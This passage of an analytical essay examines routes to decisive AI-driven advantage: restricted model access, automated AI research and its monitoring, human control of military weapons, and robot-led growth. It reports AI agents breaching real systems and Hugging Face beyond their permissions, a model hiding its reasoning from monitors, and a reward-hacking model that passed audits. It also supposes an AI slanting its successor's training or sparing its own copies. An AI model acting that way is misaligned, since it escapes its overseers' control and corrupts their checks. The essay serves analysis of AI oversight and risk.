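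Anthropic did not have power over its own government either. In June the United States issued an export control directive that suspended all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and to Fable 5, a sibling with stricter limits on security work. The directive was issued on national security grounds, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access to Mythos for selected organisations at the end of the month, after getting official permission. A few days earlier, an American official had said that Mythos found flaws in classified government systems during a government test, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin,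 2026). The government was able to suspend access to Mythos even though, by the official's account, the model could find holes in its classified systems.

India's national cyber agency received Mythos later in the year but ran only small experiments, because it didn't want to give sensitive data to a powerful model on servers it doesn't control, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Withholding that data limited what the AI could do.

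### Restricting the customers and restricting the AI

Checking customers' identities stops the wrong people from using a model, but it doesn't stop the model from misbehaving on its own, which can happen before release too. During 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems without authorisation. AFP reported in August that some of OpenAI's agents had done so. OpenAI said Astra wasn't among them, and the company paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

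OpenAI then tested whether its models would do such a thing again. It gave them very hard or impossible tasks with a forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to take the shortcut in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a similar set of tests, GPT-6 Cyber avoided the shortcut 99.93% of the time, and every time when it also had safety instructions.

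These results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a model might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. A rate of 0.07% would mean 700 cases in a million tasks of this kind. OpenAI's second line of defence is software that reads the model's reasoning and stops the model if something looks wrong. But Android Central reported that Astra can hide its reasoning from such monitors, and if it did, OpenAI would have to rely on the actions it could see.

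These incidents complicate the four-step argument because the agents gained wider access without anyone granting it, even though their developers had meant to confine them. The models were far from superintelligent, and people did regain control, but a developer can't assume that its AI has only the access it was given.

### What an attack would have required

Neither company said it would use its lead to attack anyone. But Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". In June, according to the Indian Express, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying service, to help the agency use Mythos for offensive operations.

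Some offensive work would require giving the AI little more freedom than Glasswing did. The model could look for flaws in software that a foreign ministry uses, and officers could decide whether and when to exploit them. The main difference is that the agency would keep the flaws secret instead of having them repaired. This might produce excellent intelligence about a rival, but it would fall far short of dominating it.

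To dominate a rival by cyberattack, a state would have to disable most of the rival's important networks at about the same time, before the rival could respond. That would take much more than Glasswing's terms allow. The attacker would need many copies of the AI running at once with plenty of computing power. Officers couldn't approve every move, because defenders would be reacting within minutes. The attacker would also have to trust a plan that nobody could rehearse on the rival's actual networks. The operation would need all four permissions, and an AI that had them could do a lot of damage to its own side.

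It might not work even then. AISI's simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the test begins with the attacker already inside, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Suppose it succeeded against real networks six times out of ten, as the newer version did in the simulation, and that its chances on each network were independent. A plan that required taking down ten networks would succeed completely about 0.6% of the time. On average four networks would survive, and the rival would know who had attacked it and still have its army and probably its nuclear weapons.

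The attacker would have to prepare all this before other countries' models caught up, and while Glasswing's partners were repairing the software it meant to attack. Each flaw the partners fixed in a program that both sides use left the National Security Agency with one fewer to exploit.

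## AI research automated inside the laboratory

Anthropic's lead in AI hacking lasted only a few months, because other companies were training similar models. A developer that wanted a longer lead could keep its best AI in-house and use it to build a better one, which would help build the next. Researchers call the full version of this recursive self-improvement. It needs no customers, soldiers or access to foreign networks, and rivals might learn of it late. Anthropic and OpenAI already use their AIs this way, though people still direct the work. Both companies published figures about it in 2026.

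### Permissions inside the building

A developer that uses its AI only internally still has to run many copies of it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Internal use is safer than wide external deployment because a company can cut off its own agents much more easily than it could find and stop copies working for thousands of customers or in military systems.

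The agents also have to act without waiting for people. Anthropic's made more than a billion decisions that month, and if a person took ten seconds to approve each one, the job would occupy about 17,000 people full-time, so Anthropic uses software instead. A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000. A slower system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automatic review. About 50 of those reach a person, or one for every 4.5 million decisions. The researchers who gave the agents their tasks also see the results.

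A blocking rate that low could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most bad behaviour. One way to find out is to test the monitors on a model known to misbehave. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) covers an experiment with such a model, Hacker-Opus, which cheated on its training tasks to earn reward. Anthropic's usual training monitors flagged 97% of the tasks on which it cheated at least 1% of the time. But Hacker-Opus openly described its cheating in its written reasoning, which made it easier to detect. Standard automated audits of its behaviour gave it scores similar to those of the model it was trained from.

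The audits' failure matters because this research produces another AI. Engineers can read the code that trains a model, but nobody can yet determine the resulting model's goals by inspecting it. An AI that wanted its successor to share its goals could try to slant the training data, or the tests that people use to judge the successor. So the developer has to rely on work it can't fully check, and the flaw it most needs to find would be in the system that does the next round of research.

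Research agents need computing power too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The agents don't own this computing power, and the company can take it away. But an agent that can start experiments on the company's chips can use the resource an AI would most need to copy or improve itself.

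These permissions give the developer a better AI, but it can't defeat a rival until someone uses it outside the laboratory. A longer lead might reduce what the AI must be allowed to do then, since weapons that people build and operate from its designs might be enough to defeat a rival several years behind. But by that time the developer would have a far more capable system that had spent months working on its own successors with little human approval.

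### What the companies measured

Anthropic's figures come from an index it introduced in September. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI, devised the index's scale. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1% or less in February and March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

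Anthropic's own models produced these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A model might overrate the work of AI, or credit AI with a decision that someone made in an unrecorded conversation. The index also measures shares of work, and the most important part of a project may be a very small share. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish understood outside evaluators to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

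OpenAI uses a different measure. In September it announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company left out those with an uncertain result. OpenAI didn't say how large the interventions were, which could range from answering one question to rescuing a failing experiment. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

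Neither set of figures shows how much faster the research as a whole is going. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made the work significantly faster, but that the company didn't yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold.

That answer lasted about three months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed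 up its own development?* Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. On the simplest reading, if progress ran at 1.9 times the earlier pace, AI's contribution alone would have brought it to about 1.7 times. METR also warned that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

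Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and McCandlish said that sharing what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap.

METR's estimate is higher than some earlier ones partly because it covers models Anthropic hasn't released. One earlier estimate, in a technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, was an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Rivals therefore have difficulty seeing a lead that grows inside a company, and may assume the worst.

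Anthropic's position then changed quickly. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for doubled progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A technical document from the day before said that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, hadn't met the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the document concerns one model and the filing concerns where the research is heading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

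Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also noted that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The sceptics' forecasts were evidently too low, but extrapolating from one uncertain ratio to a system that needs no people is a very large step.

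METR's finding is also weaker evidence of a decisive advantage than it seems, because it compares Anthropic with its own past. A company's lead over a rival grows only if it speeds up more than the rival does, and OpenAI says its agents are meaningfully accelerating its research too.

### Who reads the code

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discussed how much the company's AI was already speeding up its own development. By then, human code review had become the slowest part of the process, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A developer in a hurry can respond by reviewing less.

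*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a mid-sized software firm, using records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of accepted code changes per engineer within a year. The firm reached the target in ten months.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
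|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an automatic reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The firm was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, and AI wrote about 90% of them, while the firm had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

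Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. The results are reassuring for a firm worried about ordinary mistakes, but a laboratory worried about an AI that hides flaws on purpose learns almost nothing from reversal rates, since people reverse a change only after they notice something wrong with it.

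AI researchers also seem to review code less when AI helps write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For changes with such signs, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few prolific people cause it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. About half of these people's changes therefore already went without outside review before they had agents, and agents increased that share. A private laboratory may well be stricter about review than an open-source project.

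AI reviewers help, but they don't remove the problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, those who used AI for review still seemed to struggle with the volume of code. The study can't show that AI makes this worse, because interviews suggested that people with too much to review turn to AI. Of the developers asked, 89% said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid, so those comments add to what they have to read.

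### The price of supervision

Anthropic called its review problem a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a computer gains when only part of its work gets faster. It applies just as well to research. Suppose a project would take people one year. They must do a share h of it themselves, at their usual speed, and the AI does the rest s times faster. The people's part takes h years and the AI's part takes (1 − h)/s years, so the whole project speeds up by

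1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

| Share that people must do | Speed-up if the AI is 50 times faster | Speed-up if it is 500 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 34 | 83 |
| None | 50 | 500 |

If people do a share h of the work, the speed-up never exceeds 1/h, however fast the AI becomes. A developer that keeps 10% of the work for people gains almost nothing when its AI becomes ten times faster, but quadruples its pace by cutting the people's share to 1%. This gives developers a strong incentive to cut supervision, and the incentive grows as the AI improves.

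Suppose this developer is racing a rival and leads by a year of research at human speed. It keeps 10% of the work for people, so it moves at 8.5 times human speed. Its rival supervises nothing and moves at 50 times human speed. The rival gains 41.5 days of research each day, so it closes the 365-day gap in about nine days. If the developer kept only 1% of the work for people, it would still lose its lead in about three weeks.

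The example is unrealistic because it gives the trailing rival an AI as fast as the leader's. The speed comes from the quality of the AI, and the rival is behind because its AI is worse. If the rival's AI were only ten times faster than people, the rival would need about eight months to catch up, even with no supervision. Below 8.5 times, about a sixth of the leader's speed, it would never catch up. The leader's AI would also be improving in the meantime. A rival could get the full speed at once by stealing the leader's model, though it would need enough chips to run it. A developer that wants to supervise its AI without losing its lead therefore has to guard its model very well.

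The example also leaves out experiments. Much AI research consists of training a model to see what happens, and an AI can't make the chips run faster by thinking faster. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up 40% of the original year, whether people or AIs design them. Research then runs 2.4 times as fast without supervision, and 2.0 times as fast with people doing 10% of the work. The supervised developer loses a fifth of its speed instead of five-sixths, and the reckless rival needs more than two years to close the same gap. If people review one result while the chips produce the next, supervision may barely slow the research.

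How much this helps depends on how long experiments continue to limit research. OpenAI says computing power is one limit on progress and may become more important as others shrink. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but its understanding changed several times during the assessment and it had no confidence in that conclusion.

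The 2026 figures suggest that research is still closer to this slower case. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, while METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, but under the formula both figures could be true. If the AI does its part twelve times faster and about half of the work still goes at the old speed, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. The slower half would include experiments and meetings as well as supervision.

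At speeds like these, a developer can check more without quickly losing its lead. If the extra checking held it to 1.5 times its old pace while a rival moved at 2 times that pace, it would take six months to lose a lead equal to three months of research at the old pace.

### Stopping the research

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It brought the service back with much tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, because its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

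On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure surroundings after seeing signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. According to the company's figures, the computing power devoted to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of that computing power, so the total hardly changed. A developer can evidently restrain one dangerous model without giving up much, because it can use the chips for other models. For the same reason, pausing one model does little to slow a company's research as a whole.

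Anthropic rolled back three days of work on one of its Mythos models in February, according to MINT Research. In August it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. By METR's measurements, which cover this period, Anthropic's models still improved about twice as fast over the year as they had before.

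OpenAI's September pause went further. After an agent got past its network restrictions, the company said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. Agents can't do research without tools, so if OpenAI's researchers depended on those models, this would have disrupted research much more than the July pause. OpenAI said publicly that it would resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported, which left the company to judge when it had met that condition.

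A two-week stop would use up between a seventh and a half of a lead like the one to three months that Anthropic had over OpenAI in hacking. Automated research would shorten a given research lead in calendar time, so the same stop would use up more of it. If two developers both moved at 8.5 times human speed, a lead equal to one year of research at human speed would last only 43 days, and a two-week stop would use up a third of it.

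A stop also begins only when somebody notices a reason for it. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in at Hugging Face to between 11 and 13 July, so a week passed before the company acted. An AI working at fifty times human speed would have done almost a year's work in that week.

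## Military command and weapons with a person deciding

A developer that has built a better AI in private still has to use it to beat its rival, and a state would probably do that through its armed forces. If a state can win a war while people approve each use of force, it can turn its AI's superiority into military power without letting the AI fire weapons on its own.

### Approval, veto and full autonomy

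Military writers speak of a person being in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. With a person in the loop, a weapon fires only after that person has approved the particular shot. With a person on the loop, it fires unless the person vetoes the shot in time. With a person out of the loop, it picks its target and fires with nobody able to intervene. Only approval counts as tight control, because if the operator falls asleep, a weapon that needs approval does nothing, while a weapon under a veto keeps firing.

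In April 2026 the American military revised its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. According to the chapter, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current practice rather than the future war discussed in the chapter.

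### A hundred missiles in thirty seconds

The argument from speed is strongest in missile defence. Sotala cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on systems that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, whose operators had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. He doubts that this is enough time for a meaningful decision.

Suppose 100 missiles are heading for a base, the defenders have 30 seconds to launch interceptors, and an operator needs 10 seconds to judge one missile. Each operator can judge three, so the base needs 34 operators, who must divide the missiles among themselves without overlap. Keeping 34 people on duty day and night would take a staff of about 170. A rich state could afford that at a few important sites. But if the defenders had only 19 seconds, each operator could judge only one missile, and the base would need 100 operators on duty. With less than 10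 seconds, no operator could judge even one missile in time, so adding operators would not help.

A single operator could instead approve all 100 interceptions with one press, but she would have only 0.3 seconds per missile, so her approval of each shot would be a formality. Giving her a veto is little better, since she could judge only three missiles while the system fired at the other 97.

It's also unclear what the 34 operators would add, since they would see the same radar data as the computer, along with the computer's verdict. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. People can also do worse than the machine. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner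 in 1988, killing 290 people, its computers had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending.

It makes sense for states to accept a veto for interceptor batteries, and they give up little control by doing so, because a battery can hit only what flies near it.

Most air attacks are also slower than the example. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles against Ukrainian cities in October 2025. That is about 180 a day, which one person could judge in half an hour at 10 seconds each. A Shahed flies at less than 200 kilometres an hour, so defenders who spot one 100 kilometres away have at least half an hour to decide.

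### Twenty seconds per target

An army attacking ground targets usually has more time to decide than a missile crew, but it can use up that time by asking for more targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that it used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war.

*‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the magazine +972, describes how such numbers can affect human approval. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him about a system called Lavender that rated how likely Gaza's residents were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people at one stage. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man. According to the officers, the army began to rely on the list about two weeks into the war, after a sample check found it right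 about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. A *New York Times* investigation, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), supports part of Abraham's account, reporting that Israel used up its prepared targets within days and turned to a new, AI-assisted system to find more. The 20-second figure rests on anonymous testimony, and the military hasn't published records that would confirm or refute it.

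If the officers are right, it isn't obvious that the need for speed ruled out careful review of each name. A hundred analysts working 40-hour weeks, each reviewing one name an hour, could have covered all 37,000 in a little over nine weeks. Some targets would have moved in that time, and Israeli commanders wanted to hit Hamas quickly, but Hamas could not have overwhelmed Israel during those nine weeks.

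A person with twenty seconds to approve a strike cannot find out whether a man belongs to Hamas, but can notice that the proposed target is their own country's defence ministry. Such a hurried check therefore does little to protect civilians, but it could still stop an AI from openly turning an army against its government, as long as the map on the screen is accurate. A simple separate program could plot the coordinates, so the approver wouldn't have to rely on the AI to show where the target is. The approver would be much less likely to notice if the AI chose among real enemy targets for its own benefit, for example by sparing a data centre where it kept a copy of its own code.

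### Drones that lose their signal

In Ukraine, a typical strike by a first-person-view drone, which its pilot steers through an onboard camera, takes three to six people. CSIS lists a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosives and a commander who decides whether to strike. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones of all kinds a month. If 300,000 of them each needed a minute of a commander's attention, that would take 5,000 hours, or about 30 people working full-time. The other jobs take far more labour, and software could do much of it while a person still made every decision to strike.

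Jamming or hills can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and locks on, and software steers the drone the rest of the way even if the signal disappears. Kateryna Bondar estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still approves the strike, but nobody can call it off once the link is gone, just as nobody can call back an artillery shell after firing it.

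According to CSIS, automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine, but nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself. Russia has come closest with its V2U drone, which Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 can search for targets and choose them on its own. CSIS describes the V2U as fully autonomous and elsewhere writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that nobody has. It is unclear how often the V2U chooses a target without a person in practice.

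A drone that hunts for trucks 50 kilometres behind the front may have no link to a person who could approve a strike. One alternative to full autonomy is a drone that unrolls an optical fibre behind it, and both armies now fly these. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but jamming can't affect it, and the pilot stays in control until impact.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. (The Trump administration now calls the department the Department of War.) The directive requires designers to build weapons that let their users apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any decision to use force. It doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, but most of them need approval from senior officials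 before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

Semi-autonomous weapons, such as Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance, attack only targets that a person has selected, and they don't need the review. Neither do supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, so it places no limit on an AI that attacks a rival's networks.

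Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that nobody has defined an appropriate level of judgment or who decides what it is. It also noted that the 2023 edition had replaced "shall" with "will". A Pentagon official said the change was only a matter of house style.

CSIS objects that people apply the directive to drones and missiles but not to the software that commands them, which increasingly decides what to strike. It wants the definition to include any such software that can select and attack targets without further human input. That definition still wouldn't cover software that proposes targets to a person, even if the person approves each one in 20 seconds.

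On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department doesn't appear to have published a new version. The memorandum requires that military AI be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so an army could meet that standard by giving a person only a veto over what the system does.

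A draft Senate defence bill would write the requirement for appropriate human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department could then no longer drop the requirement on its own, but the bill wouldn't clarify the phrase. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, and Australia wasn't one of them.

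Meanwhile the department plans to spend far more on autonomy. CSIS reports that the group in charge of autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the department requested about $54 billion for it for 2027. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

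### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't define control or set up a way to check it. The statement covers the decision to launch but not the warnings that lead to it. An AI that told a president that missiles were on the way might have more influence than one that could launch the weapons itself. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

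Both sides gave up little by making the promise because they can wait before launching. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea that would survive a first strike, so a president can hold fire until warheads have landed. Even the Soviet Union, which feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, rejected a fully automatic system. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), it instead built a system that left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

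### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the American government went to court over the company's limits on the military's use of its AI, Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court petition that gives Anthropic's account of how the dispute began. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government users, and in September of that year insisted that Claude be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

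Talks collapsed over the winter, and in early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The label, which the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview on 20 November with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research. Michael said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and that a supplier to weapons makers can't work under those terms. These restrictions are much broader than the two in Anthropic's petition, so he and the company are not describing the same offer. Michael may have had Anthropic's earlier or general terms in mind.

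In court the government gave more specific reasons. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

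On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations. She found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its "arrogance", as Fortune (2026) reported, and that this violated the company's right to free speech. But she wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

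Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the difference largely to the wording of the two laws. The law Lin considered is about sabotage by an "adversary", while the one the appeals court considered covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The majority thought that Anthropic could constrain military operations simply because it trains the model, and that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public views. The dissenting judge thought that the second law also requires malicious intent.

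On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the military had kept using Claude. CNBC reported that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, though Michael now says that the department doesn't use it for war.

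The Pentagon says its AI doesn't choose or strike targets by itself, so its dispute with Anthropic is mostly about who gets to refuse later. Anthropic reasonably fears a government that wanted to remove people from the decision, and its limit on autonomous weapons would be a check on that. The department reasonably fears that soldiers' lives would depend on a model that somebody else trained and that might refuse a lawful order. Nobody can yet train a model that reliably refuses only the orders it should.

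NSPM-11 supports the department's position. It tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that soldiers depend on. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which according to the Council on Foreign Relations is largely considered a response to the Anthropic dispute. If this works, the armed forces will be able to shut off the AI, but the company that built it won't.

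### Who has to hurry

Missile crews have to hurry because the enemy chooses when to attack, but a state that plans to dominate a rival can choose when to strike. Suppose its AI proposes 2,000 targets for an opening strike. Fifty officers, each reviewing one target an hour, could check them all in a 40-hour week, and a few days of delay would matter little as long as the rival didn't find out. So the need for speed is no reason to remove the person from decisions about planned targets.

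Moving targets give an attacker a better reason to use weapons that act without a person's approval. Russia and China both carry some of their nuclear missiles on trucks. To disarm either country, an attacker would have to find and destroy every truck before its crew could fire. If there were 200 trucks, the attacker could assign each one to an officer watching live video, who would need only seconds to approve the strike. But that would require 200 working video links deep inside a country whose army is trying to cut them, so the attacker might well prefer weapons that can finish the job alone. Ukrainian drone pilots face the same jamming problem on a smaller scale, but they can control a drone through a cable, which wouldn't work here.

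In the past, finding truck-mounted missile launchers was the hard part. During the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's launchers, and an official American survey later found no firm proof that they had destroyed even one. An AI that could find launchers from satellite images and intercepted signals would help far more than one that could fire faster. As with the Soviet bomb plants in the 1940s, the AI could do this as an adviser, but people would have to trust its answer.

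If the strike destroyed 95% of the trucks, ten would be left. If their crews fired, the attacker would need missile defences that worked within seconds, with a person able at most to veto a shot. A state could fight this way and let its AI fire only at incoming missiles. The state would still have to find the rival's missile submarines, and letting the AI fire without approval wouldn't help with that.

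## Economic growth through wide deployment

A state could dominate its rivals through economic growth instead of hunting for their missile trucks. If AI made its economy grow much faster than everyone else's, it might come to produce nearly everything in the world without using force. This route needs wide deployment more clearly than any other, because an AI kept in a laboratory can't build houses or generate electricity. It is less clear whether this route also needs an AI that acts without approval.

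### Robots that build robots

An economy today can build more machines, but it can't manufacture people to run them, so it consumes most of what it produces. Robots able to do all physical work would remove this limit, because they could also build more robots and the factories that make them. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is named for the runaway growth that might follow. Both authors work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

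Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start with human workers, who would wear cameras and microphones while an AI told each of them how to do the job better. They guess that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level. Robots would then replace the workers, and eventually machines too small to see would do the building.

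One estimate of how fast robots could multiply compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing adds about $1 of value a year for every $2 of buildings and equipment, so at that rate automated factories would need about two years to produce a copy of themselves. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. A second estimate assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 each. The robot would earn back its cost in five months, though building the extra factories quickly would bring this closer to a year.

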